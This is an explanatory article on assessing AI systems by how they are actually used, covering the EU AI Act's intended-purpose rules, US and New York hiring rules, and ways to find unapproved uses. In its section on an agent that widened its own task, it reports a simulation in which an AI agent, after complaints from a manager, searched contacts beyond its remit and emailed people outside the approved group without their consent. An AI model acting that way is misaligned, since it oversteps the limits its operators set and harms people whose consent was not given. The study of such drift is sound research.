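# Assessing the risk of deployed AI systems by how they are used

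## Intended purpose, actual use and why risk depends on use

An AI system is software that infers from its input how to produce predictions, text, recommendations or decisions. Its risk, in the usual technical sense, is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Organisations that build, buy or regulate AI systems usually assess this risk before deployment, and they begin by asking what the system is for. They scrutinise a tool for reading chest scans much more closely than one for suggesting films.

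People do not always use an AI system for its intended purpose. The problem is greatest with chatbots and writing assistants, which will answer almost any request. When staff use such a system for a new task, its risk can change greatly even though its code has not changed. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) traces many of AI's effects to how people adapt to it, misuse it or over-rely on it in particular settings, which tests of a model's capabilities largely miss. Assessing a deployed system by its use means examining those settings directly.

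### Providers, deployers and purposes

Much of the vocabulary comes from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, whose terms are listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. If a hospital licenses a dictation tool from a software company, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring system is both. Someone who uses a chatbot for private purposes is neither a provider nor a deployer.

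A system's intended purpose is the use its provider states in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. For the dictation tool, that might be turning a doctor's spoken notes into text for the patient's record. The hospital's own plans for the tool do not affect its intended purpose.

Actual use is what people do with the system after deployment, including who uses it, on what data and for which decisions. If nurses at the hospital also record conversations with relatives and file the transcripts as evidence that the family agreed to a treatment, that is part of the actual use, even if no one documented it.

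Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that the provider could have expected from normal human behaviour. For example, if the instructions tell doctors to check every transcript, a provider should still expect that a tired doctor will sometimes sign one unread. The word "misuse" is a little harsh, since these users often mean well and may never have seen the instructions.

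A change of use is a shift from the assessed use to a different one. Managers may decide on it, as when the hospital extends the dictation tool to its emergency department. It can also happen gradually, through convenient shortcuts, without anyone deciding on it. There is then no obvious moment when anyone would think to repeat the assessment.

### Model, system and workflow

In conversation, "the AI" can mean a trained model, the product around it, or the whole arrangement in which staff act on its output. An assessor has to distinguish between these, because they may learn little about the whole arrangement from evidence about the model.

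In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the line between model and system blurred. They proposed a distinction for today's neural networks. A model consists of trained parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system consists of one or more models, an interface that takes in input and delivers output, and the configuration that connects the parts. The system prompt, the standing instructions that the software supplies to the model along with a user's request, is therefore part of the system and not the model, as is any database of documents that the software searches before it answers. Under this definition, a model is never a system by itself, because it cannot receive anything from the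 world or affect it alone.

The distinction between a model and an application built on it can matter in court. A Chinese court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court faulted the application's developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the material.

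The workflow around a system includes who asks the question, who reads the answer, what that person then decides and who could still stop a bad decision. Context of use is a broader term that covers the task, users, data, decision and safeguards that surround a system in one deployment. A tourist translating a menu and an official translating an asylum interview may use the same app. An error in the menu may lead the tourist to order a meal they don't like, but a wrong date in the interview can make a truthful applicant look like a liar, and the applicant may have no way to notice the error.

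Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, put the relation into a formula:

B = f(M, S, C)

B is the behaviour of the deployed system and M is the model. S is the scaffolding around the model, such as its prompt, memory, search functions, tools and user interface. C is the deployment context, meaning the users, the field of work and the oversight. Two imagined clinical deployments of the same model illustrate how S can affect B. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. Testing the model alone cannot distinguish these deployments, because M is the same in both. Such testing is enough only if S and C are fixed or make no difference,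 and neither is usually true in working deployments.

The logic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how much a model's surroundings matter in practice. An experiment by Vishwarupe and colleagues offers some evidence. Across 180 transcripts from three models, it compared prompts ranging from a plain chatbot to explicit instructions to help users check the answers. The explicit instructions raised one model's score to the top of the scale but left another's unchanged. An assessor therefore cannot score the model and the safeguard separately and add the results, and a safeguard that works today may stop working when the provider replaces the model.

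### A writing assistant that ranks applicants

Suppose an employer buys a general writing assistant to draft job adverts. The provider markets it for drafting and editing business text. Before approving it, the employer considers that an advert might state the wrong salary or include a phrase that puts off older applicants. Neither error is trivial, but the employer reasonably judges the risk to be low because the recruiter and the hiring manager both read the whole draft, and anyone can point out a mistake once the advert is published.

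Some months later, a recruiter has two days to shortlist several hundred applications for one post. She pastes the CVs into the assistant and asks it to rank them against the advert it helped her write. The list looks sensible, and she mentions it to colleagues. Before long most of the team works this way, though nobody has bought anything, changed a setting or asked for permission.

M and S in the formula are the same as on the day of approval, but C has changed, and that alone makes the old assessment useless. The people most exposed to errors are now the applicants, who may lose a chance of a job and who never see the ranking. Errors are also much harder to catch. A recruiter can judge an advert by reading all of it, but one who reads only the top ten of three hundred CVs won't see a good candidate in place 140. Finding her would mean reading the CVs that the ranking was supposed to save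 people from reading. The risk is clearly higher, though a proper rating is needed to determine by how much.

The example is invented, but real recruiters describe similar uses. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States between September and December 2025. One asked ChatGPT for a percentage match between each CV and the job description, and called the result a helpful tip. Another used her office's internal tool for the first screening of candidates and saw no need to double-check whom it had filtered out. The researchers sought out people who already used generative AI in hiring, so we cannot tell from the interviews how common these practices are. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, suspect that many organisations screen CVs with general models not adapted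 to the task. They also mention anecdotal evidence of individual recruiters doing so without their employer's approval, and say that business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to get.

The interviews also suggest that the move from drafting to ranking can be gradual. Recruiters had AI write job descriptions, then interview questions, then the scoring rubrics for judging candidates, then summaries of the candidates. An employer might well think that approval to use AI for writing adverts also covers writing rubrics, but a rubric helps decide who gets the job. One recruitment director told Surati and colleagues that his team had used an AI-generated rubric without reviewing it. The rubric included an item the interviewers had never asked about, which made the candidate rankings worse.

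A person who sees an AI system's suggestion before making the final choice is a weaker check on the system than they may seem. Most of the recruiters in the interviews said that they make the final choice themselves. In an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between equally qualified candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations, some of them racially biased. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI advice or neutral advice, but followed the bias when the advice was biased. These results may not fully carry over to real hiring, where a recruiter who knows the post well might resist more, but an employer would be unwise to treat the recruiter's judgement as a full safeguard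 without testing it.

Drafting and ranking also require different abilities. A good advert is clear and accurate, whereas a good ranking, as Castleman and colleagues define it, depends on qualifications relevant to the job and is unaffected by anything else, including the applicant's name. An employer that had checked the assistant's adverts for a year would still not know whether its rankings met either requirement.

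People may use an AI system in ways its provider forbids. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* describes a hypothetical case in which an acceptable-use policy prohibits filtering job applications with Microsoft's Copilot, but an employee screens CVs with it anyway. The policy helps establish what the provider intended, which has legal weight, but the employer cannot learn from it how its recruiters actually use Copilot.

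### Why the stated purpose is enough for some systems

An assessor can judge the risk of a narrow AI system largely from its stated purpose. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and harms* page describes narrow systems as ones that developers design and train for a specific task, with medical diagnosis and facial recognition among its examples. The purpose of a tool that marks suspected tumours on chest scans, for instance, determines its input, its output, its likely user and the decision that follows. The tool cannot do unrelated tasks such as ranking job applicants. An assessor can therefore foresee that it may miss a tumour or flag a healthy patient, and can count both kinds of error on scans with known diagnoses before any hospital uses it.

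The tool's actual use may still differ from the use it was tested for. A hospital may run it on children when the test scans came from adults, or radiologists may gradually stop looking at scans that it leaves unmarked. These changes deserve attention, but an assessor who knows hospitals could quickly list most of them.

A general-purpose AI system can serve many purposes its provider did not list. ChatGPT and the employer's writing assistant are both examples. Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, explain how the older habit of assessment arose. Developers used to build a model for each problem, such as whether to approve a loan, from data they had gathered for that problem, so judging the model in effect meant judging its use. This is no longer true of foundation models, the large models underneath today's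 chatbots, because each can be used for many purposes. Such a model may occasionally produce a false summary. That hardly matters if somebody wants the gist of a film review, but it may matter very much if the document is a contract, so the risk differs even when the error rate is the same.

Piorkowski and colleagues treat some risks, such as a tendency to make things up, as belonging to the model whatever it is used for. An organisation can reuse that part of an assessment when it puts the model to a new use, but it still has to examine the new use and its context.

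Safety engineers faced a similar problem before chatbots existed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows a concept from automated driving called the operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which a system should work properly. A car that drives itself safely on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe in city streets or heavy rain. Aviation authorities likewise certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no standard procedure for a generic vehicle. Khlaaf argues that without such boundaries, a general model has too many possible applications for anyone to evaluate its risk. She proposes a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

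Assessing only the intended uses makes the task manageable, but it leaves out uses that no one intended. No one at the employer intended the assistant to rank applicants, so an assessor who starts from the list of approved uses will reassess the adverts, find no problem with them, and miss the ranking.

### The order of work

The assessment therefore begins with finding out what people do with the system. At the employer, this means learning that recruiters paste in CVs, how often they do so, for which posts and what they do with the resulting list. Assessors then rate each use separately by how bad an error would be, how likely it is, how many people it would reach and whether anyone would notice. The adverts may need no further action, but the ranking will need either a ban that the employer can enforce or a test with real recruiters and realistic CVs, because failures can also come from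 how recruiters read the list.

If the ranking passes and the employer allows it, the next step is monitoring, because applicants, recruiters and the model itself will all change. The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written mainly for public bodies, sets out a similar process in which departments identify, assess, treat, monitor and report on risks. It warns that an AI system has no final version to validate against, and lists a change in the context of use as one possible source of new risks.

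The last step is review, either after something has gone wrong or on a date fixed in advance. If an applicant complains, the employer might compare past rankings with the CVs and then restrict or end the practice. The employer also revisits the list of uses during a review, because recruiters may by then be using the assistant for something else, such as deciding which of last year's rejected candidates to call back.

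## How rules classify AI systems by intended purpose

Under the European Union's AI Act, the provider of the employer's writing assistant decides its legal category before sale, based on the purpose the provider has stated. If the assistant counts as high-risk, the provider must show that it meets a set of legal requirements, and the deployer takes on duties too. Otherwise, most of those duties don't apply. The category therefore largely determines whether the Act requires anyone to examine the ranking of applicants.

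### What counts as the intended purpose

Under Article 3(12) of the AI Act, a system's intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use that the provider states. The provider of a chest-scan tool can therefore state that it is intended only for scans of adults, and only when a radiologist also reads the scan.

Under Article 3(13), reasonably foreseeable misuse can also result from interaction with other systems, for example when an employer's applicant database automatically passes CVs to the assistant. Providers of high-risk systems must account for such misuse when they manage risks, but misuse does not make a system high-risk.

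The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation on 19 May 2026, gives the most detailed official explanation of these definitions. The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft's chapter on sensitive uses equates "intended to be used" with the purpose the provider has defined, except for two entries in the list of uses. If that purpose includes no listed use, the system cannot be high-risk on that basis. A system can be high-risk before anyone uses it, so a CV-ranking product must meet the requirements when its provider puts it on sale.

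### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Article 6* page describes two ways an AI system can be classified as high-risk. One, based on product safety law, applies when the system is a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I of the AI Act, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to check the product before sale. The Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery as an example.

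The other route to high-risk classification is Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk by this route only if its intended purpose includes a listed use, not merely because people use it in one of these areas. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it under certain conditions. For recruitment, it includes targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates.

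The European Commission interprets "evaluation" broadly in its draft. A system evaluates candidates if it scores or ranks them and appreciably influences the decision, even if it does not determine who is hired. One of the draft's high-risk examples is a tool that produces a list such as the "top 5 candidates" and lets recruiters override it. This use is still on the list of high-risk uses because the recruiters' involvement does not change what the tool is for. That seems right, given the experiment in which people followed biased recommendations.

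Two systems can do much the same computation and still fall into different categories. According to the draft, the recruitment entry does not cover a tool that compares a candidate's CV with a vacancy and suggests improvements, because the candidate controls the tool and the employer never sees its advice. A tool that makes a similar comparison for the employer and reports who fits best is high-risk.

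### The exemption for minor tasks

Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system whose purpose is on the Annex III list if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type or finding duplicates.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a text.
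- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence those decisions without proper human review.
- It prepares material for a later assessment, for example by indexing files.

A provider needs to meet only one of the conditions to obtain the exemption. According to the European Commission, the provider does not have to show separately that the risk is low. The Commission accepts that some risk may remain, but it wants the conditions read narrowly. A provider cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring that a person be involved.

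The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their likely performance at work, and a system that ranks applicants by suitability almost certainly does this. The Commission also writes that scoring or ranking is likely to affect an assessment too much to count as a narrow procedural task. A provider that sold the assistant for ranking CVs would therefore be very unlikely to qualify for the exemption.

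The assistant's original use may be high-risk, depending on exactly what the assistant does. In one example from the draft, the Commission would exempt an AI system that writes job descriptions from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has already fixed. It would classify the system as high-risk if the system worked out the necessary qualifications itself from a general description of the post, or if it also compared CVs with the description it had written and recommended candidates. The Commission explains in a footnote that a job description can strongly influence who succeeds, and that one based on past recruitment may put some groups at a disadvantage.

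Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant for "an advert for a warehouse supervisor" and keeps whatever requirements it lists. This use is closer to the high-risk example than to the exempt one. If her colleague types in the requirements and asks only for better wording, that use fits the exempt example. The employer approved both uses as drafting, and the provider probably grouped them together too. An assessor who asked only whether the team used the assistant for adverts would miss the difference.

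The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies. It must document the system's intended purpose, the condition it relies on and why the system does no profiling. It must also register the system in an EU database, though FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, reports that a 2026 amendment to the Act lightened this duty. If a system is exempt, the high-risk duties don't apply to its provider or deployers. National authorities can ask for the documents, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to escape the rules.

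### Systems presented as useful for everything

A chatbot provider could try to avoid these rules by stating no particular purpose or a very general one. Paragraphs 10 to 14 of the draft guidelines deal with this.

Paragraph 10 repeats the definitions of intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. In paragraph 11, the European Commission tells providers to describe the intended use unambiguously, and to describe each setting if a system is meant for several. Under paragraph 12, which matters most for general-purpose systems, if a provider's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat the high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. This applies particularly where those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do.

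A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this result, and it has no effect if the provider's examples or general presentation promote a high-risk use. The provider must describe any limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials. Paragraph 13 leaves the classification to the provider, under the supervision of national authorities.

Under paragraph 12, the boundary between intended use and foreseeable misuse depends partly on how carefully the provider describes the system. A provider of a general assistant can easily foresee that a recruiter might use it to rank applicants. Ranking is part of the assistant's intended purpose if the provider advertises it for "every task in your office", but not if the provider consistently presents it as a tool for drafting and editing and excludes the assessment of candidates in all its materials.

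In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), the law firm DLA Piper says that paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The firm expects providers to find this presumption hard to rebut because many openly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions.

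In the draft, the Commission looks past labels such as "support tool" to what a recruitment product is meant to do in a decision. Under paragraph 12, the evidence for this is the provider's own materials and the system's abilities. If a provider consistently excludes ranking, its product stays out of the category even if thousands of recruiters use it for ranking anyway. The commentary also describes the draft as testing a tool's impact in the setting where people use it, rather than its stated purpose, which goes further than the text.

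### When the employer becomes the provider

The Act has a separate rule for customers who put a system to a new use. The European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways a deployer or another party takes on a provider's duties: putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or changing the intended purpose of a system that was not classified as high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The third, in Article 25(1)(c), expressly includes general-purpose AI systems.

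The employer's position depends on how the provider marketed the assistant. If the provider presented it as suitable for anything, then on the Commission's reading it was high-risk from the start, the provider should have met the requirements, and the employer is only the deployer of a high-risk system. (If the provider had wrongly classified the assistant as low-risk, the two might well disagree about whether Article 25(1)(c) applies, since it refers to a system that "has not been classified as high-risk".) If the provider instead limited the assistant to drafting and consistently excluded ranking, an employer that adopts it for ranking changes its purpose to a listed one and becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

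The employer may also get little help from the original provider. Article 25(2) normally requires that provider to cooperate with the new one by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The employer would then have to prove that the assistant meets the requirements without that documentation or access. Few employers could do that for a model they did not build, so in practice most would have to stop the ranking or buy a product whose provider intends it for that purpose.

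It is harder to say when the change happens. If the head of recruitment writes the ranking into the team's procedures or gives staff a standard prompt for it, the employer has clearly given the assistant a new purpose. In the example, however, the practice spread without any such decision.

One could argue that the employer is not yet a provider. To "modify the intended purpose" sounds like a deliberate act, and a single employee does not normally set an organisation's purposes, especially if she is breaking its rules. An employer that bans the practice and enforces the ban would have a reasonable defence. However, Article 25(1)(c) does not mention a management decision or even knowledge. The Act defines a deployer as an organisation that uses a system under its authority, and the recruiters rank applicants during working hours to fill the employer's posts. If only a formal decision counted,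 an employer could avoid a provider's duties by not making one.

The second reading fits the aim of the Act better, at least once managers know about the ranking and let it continue. The answer for the first few days, before any manager has heard of the ranking, remains doubtful. Neither the wording of Article 25 nor the draft guidelines settles the point. In a footnote to paragraph 14, the European Commission says it is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 that will explain more fully when each of the three circumstances applies.

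### Dates and unfinished guidance

No employer in this position has to act on the high-risk rules yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, the rules for Annex III systems begin to apply on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in the regulated products listed in Annex I on 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, introduced the postponement, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. One reason was a lack of technical standards, which matter because providers that follow official European standards can presume they comply with the matching requirements. The standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, and the Parliament's timeline lists only one standard published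 by October 2026, on quality management.

Neither set of guidelines appears to be final as of early December 2026. The consultation on classification closed on 23 July, and Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final text by the end of the year. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report from June, describes the guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification as still in development. The reading of paragraph 12 above could therefore change before any provider has to comply with it.

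### Objective evidence of intent

United States law on medical devices also starts from intended use, but it lets the authorities look beyond the seller's documents. The federal regulation 21 CFR 801.4 defines intended use as the "objective intent" of those legally responsible for a device's labelling. The authorities can infer that intent from labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the device's design or the circumstances in which the seller distributes it.

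The Food and Drug Administration could thus hold a company to the use it built and sold a device for, even if the label stated a different one. If a similar test applied to the writing assistant, a regulator could consider evidence that the provider's brochures leave out. An exclusion in the manual would count for little if the provider had added a button for uploading fifty CVs at once, or if its sales staff had shown recruiters how to rank candidates. The Commission's paragraph 12 is similar in that it refers to a system's functions, but the American rule lets a regulator consider a wider range of facts.

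If a seller knows that people use its device for a purpose it neither labels nor advertises, that knowledge can also be evidence of intent under the rule. Since a 2021 amendment, however, the rule has stated that such knowledge alone is not enough to establish intent when health care providers use an authorised device for an unapproved purpose. Doctors often have good reasons for doing so, and manufacturers had worried that merely learning of it would expose them to legal action.

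Intended use can also change after the first sale. A distributor that sells a device for a new purpose must supply labelling for that purpose, much as Article 25 passes duties along the value chain. But the rule applies to those who label and sell devices, so it does not cover a hospital whose staff gradually find a new use for a device they already own. The manufacturer may never hear of the change. The recruiters' ranking is a change of this sort, and even a thorough search for the provider's intent would not reveal it.

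### The system's part in a decision

Other rules classify a use by how much a decision depends on the system's output. In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, to federal agencies. Under the memorandum, an agency's AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to employment or human safety. AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, and an agency that disagrees about a particular use must document why.

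Under this test, the assistant's sales material would hardly matter. If a federal agency's recruiters shortlisted people from the assistant's ranking, the agency would have to consider the ranking separately from the adverts. This suits general-purpose systems much better than a single label for the whole product. But the agency needs to know about the ranking, and "principal basis" is open to argument. A recruiter may sincerely call the list one factor among several even though it determined which CVs she opened.

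New York City applies a similar test to private employers. Local Law 144 of 2021 covers automated employment decision tools, which issue a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

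The city's rules for applying the law limit "substantially assist or replace" to three situations: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement. When a tool ranks three hundred applicants, whether its use fits one of these situations depends on which applicant one considers. Only the ranking counted for the woman in 140th place, because no one read her CV, while the top ten applicants also had their CVs read carefully and were interviewed. An employer that thinks mainly of the people it interviewed could conclude in good faith that the law does not apply.

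Early evidence suggested that very few employers considered themselves covered. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires, searching as a job seeker would. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had a visible audit. These figures come from the first months of enforcement and may not hold today.

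The researchers did not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool fell outside the definition, or might be ignoring its duties, and its website does not show which. The researchers called this "null compliance" and traced it to the discretion the law gives employers to decide whether their own use is covered.

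A later audit by the New York State Comptroller, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two about these tools. Three in four of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline did not reach the right office.

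The 17 cases are potential violations, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a rate for the city. The comparison is still informative, because both reviews covered the same companies and reached very different counts. Complaints are a poor guide to violations. An applicant can hardly complain about a ranking she doesn't know exists, and she won't receive the notice that would tell her about it if the employer has decided that the law does not apply.

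### What providers gain from a fixed purpose

New York's experience helps to explain why the EU starts from the provider's stated purpose. A test of actual use relies on the organisation using the system to judge whether the rules apply. That organisation knows most about the use, but it also saves money if the use is not covered. Under the AI Act, the provider classifies its own system and has a similar interest in a lenient result. But it classifies each product once, largely from documents that an authority can read without visiting each customer.

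Defenders of classifying by intended purpose also argue that it provides legal certainty. The European Commission argues that an exhaustive list of uses keeps the rules targeted, spares most systems an unnecessary burden, and gives a classification the same effect in every member state. If classification depended on actual use instead, the same assistant could be high-risk at one employer and not at another, and its provider could become liable because of how a recruiter it didn't know used it. However, DLA Piper expects borderline recruitment tools to need case-by-case analysis even with the guidelines.

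Timing is probably the better argument. Before anyone uses the system, a provider has to choose suitable data, document its tests, and build in some safeguards, such as a way to record what the system does or an interface that shows a recruiter why it preferred one candidate. If these duties began only after harmful use had appeared, the first applicants would be harmed before the duties applied. The Act sets the duties before sale, so the provider has to do this work while changes are still fairly cheap.

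This argument works well for a product sold for ranking, but it is little help to applicants when an employer ranks them with a product sold for something else, because their protection then depends on Article 25 and on someone noticing the new use. Some of the Act's duties continue after sale, such as providers' duty to monitor high-risk systems, and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately according to their capabilities. It also requires certain deployers of Annex III systems to assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using the system, and to update the assessment when relevant circumstances change. Deployers can only make that update if they know how their staff now use the system. The assessment duty starts on 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*,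 from November 2026.

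## Finding out how a system is used

An employer can only reassess a use it knows about, and the approval documents for the writing assistant mention only adverts. An assessor therefore has to look for other uses, and it helps to know how they usually arise.

### How use moves away from what was approved

Staff often find a new task for a tool they already have, as the recruiter did. With a general-purpose system, they only need to write a new prompt.

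Providers also change how people use a system by adding features. If an update gave the writing assistant a button for comparing documents, recruiters who had never thought of asking for a ranking might try one. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Participants said it was hard to keep up with vendors' releases and to check new features against policy before staff started using them.

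People who never use a system may also rely on its outputs. A recruiter may save the assistant's ranking of applicants in a shared folder, where a manager in another department finds it and uses it to fill a different post. The manager may not know that an AI system produced the ranking, or which job advert it compared the applicants with, and he won't appear among the assistant's users.

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as search and email. Its uses can expand as it is given more permissions. An employer might let an agent read the recruitment mailbox to find missing references, then let it send reminders, and later let it answer applicants. Each extension looks small, but after the last one the agent can turn someone down without a recruiter reading the message.

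People also use personal accounts, perhaps because the approved tool is slow or because their employer has banned what they want to do. A ban on ranking could therefore lead people to rank on personal accounts, which the employer can't see.

Scholars of surveillance and technology law call the spread of a system beyond its original purpose function creep. In 2021 the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops defined it more narrowly, as a change that imperceptibly transforms what a data-processing system properly does and is contestable for that reason. A common example is Eurodac, a database of asylum seekers' fingerprints that the European Union built to determine which country should handle an asylum claim and later opened to police searches. Koops's definition helps to distinguish function creep from growth in use. If recruiters draft twice as many adverts with the assistant, its use has grown, but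 it still does the job the employer assessed. If even one recruiter uses it to rank applicants, it is doing a different job.

### An agent that widened its own task

An agent's use can widen even when nobody gives it new permissions. In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated an agent at a fictional asset manager in Hong Kong with 38 staff. The agent could search a database of 415 invented contacts and send emails, which went only to a log. Its task was to send quarterly performance updates to contacts who were existing clients, counted as professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main comparison, only 14 contacts met all three conditions.

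Voroshilov ran two versions of the agent's system prompt 15 times each, using deepseek-chat for both. One version stated the conditions, while the other said only that the agent helped the team with client communications and quarterly reporting. A simulated manager then complained up to six times that the agent had reached too few people, but never told it to drop a condition.

The agent emailed people outside the approved group in 13 of 15 runs with the vague prompt and, according to the results table, in four of 15 with the conditions stated. The abstract gives two instead of four, but that is the paper's figure for a milder version with three complaints. In the worst run, the agent emailed 220 people, and the firm could not demonstrate consent for 131 of them. That is about 60 per cent, not the 94 per cent the paper reports, which matches the share who were ineligible for any reason.

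The simulation also shows why reading a system's outputs may not reveal a change of use. Every email was well written and had the right figures, so a compliance officer checking them one by one would have found nothing wrong. The problem was who received them. In all 30 runs the agent also searched for contacts outside the approved group, even when it then emailed only eligible clients. An assessor could have seen this only in a record of the agent's searches.

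Voroshilov calls the result an existence proof, and it does not show how often real agents do this. The study covers one imaginary firm and one task, Voroshilov alone judged what counted as a breach, and only two runs repeated the failure on a second model. Voroshilov also has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance and developed the controls that the paper recommends. The difference in results between the two prompts is harder to dismiss, because the model, data and complaints were the same in both. An employer can easily check whether anyone has written down the limits of its agents' tasks where the agents will read them.

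### Inventories

An inventory lists an organisation's AI systems and what people do with them. The staff responsible for each system usually fill in a form with its name, provider, purpose, users and data. Banks have long kept such lists of their models. Memorandum M-25-21, described above, requires most US federal agencies to inventory their AI use cases at least once a year and to publish a version of the list.

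A list with one row per system can leave out uses that matter to the risk assessment. The employer's row for the assistant will read "drafting job adverts", and it will look complete even while recruiters use the assistant to rank applicants. If the list has one row per use, the ranking needs its own row, with its own users, data and decision. An assessor needs these details anyway to rate the risk. The assessor can also compare the list with other evidence, since any use that appears there but has no row is either new or forgotten.

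But an inventory contains only what somebody knew about and reported. The recruiter who pasted in the CVs probably didn't think she was starting a new AI use case, and an annual form sent to the IT department won't reach her. Voroshilov treats agents that a firm doesn't know about as a matter for its inventory and leaves them out of the simulation, so the simulation gives no evidence of how many an inventory would find.

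### Access and purchase records

Technical and financial records can show AI use that people forget or choose not to report. An assessor can collect licence lists, sign-in records, expense claims and network records of visits to chatbot websites. These show which tools people use, in which departments and how often, and sometimes reveal a subscription charged to a company card. For agents, the assessor also needs a list of the mailboxes, folders and databases each one can reach. Voroshilov's agent could search all 415 contacts, although its task concerned only 14 of them. Anyone reviewing its permissions could have noticed this before it sent an email.

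Purchase, account and usage records rarely show what task people are using an AI system for. For instance, recruiters who were given an assistant to write job adverts can start using it to rank applicants without buying anything or opening new accounts. An assessor might notice that they use the assistant most in the week after a vacancy closes, when the advert is no longer up. That would suggest they are using it for something else, but the assessor would still have to ask them what. The records also miss new AI features in software the employer already owns, and anything people do on their own phones.

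### Surveys

A survey can find uses of AI that don't appear in an employer's records if it asks about them in terms that staff recognise. A recruiter who regards an AI tool's ranking of candidates as a helpful tip may honestly answer no to "Do you use AI to make hiring decisions?" She would be less likely to misunderstand "In the past month, have you pasted a CV into an AI tool?"

Large public surveys show that many uses of a general-purpose system can be in a sensitive field. In a June 2026 survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of US adults said they used AI chatbots. Pew then asked those 1,919 respondents about eight possible health and medical reasons for doing so. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports the results as shares of all 3,488 adults in the survey. It found that 34% used chatbots for at least one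 of these reasons. A quarter used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

Pew weighted its sample to represent US adults. But it asked whether people "ever" used chatbots for each reason, so it counted someone who did so once the same as someone who does so every week. It also relied on people's own accounts, and the answers don't show how many of the 15% stayed at home when they should have seen a doctor.

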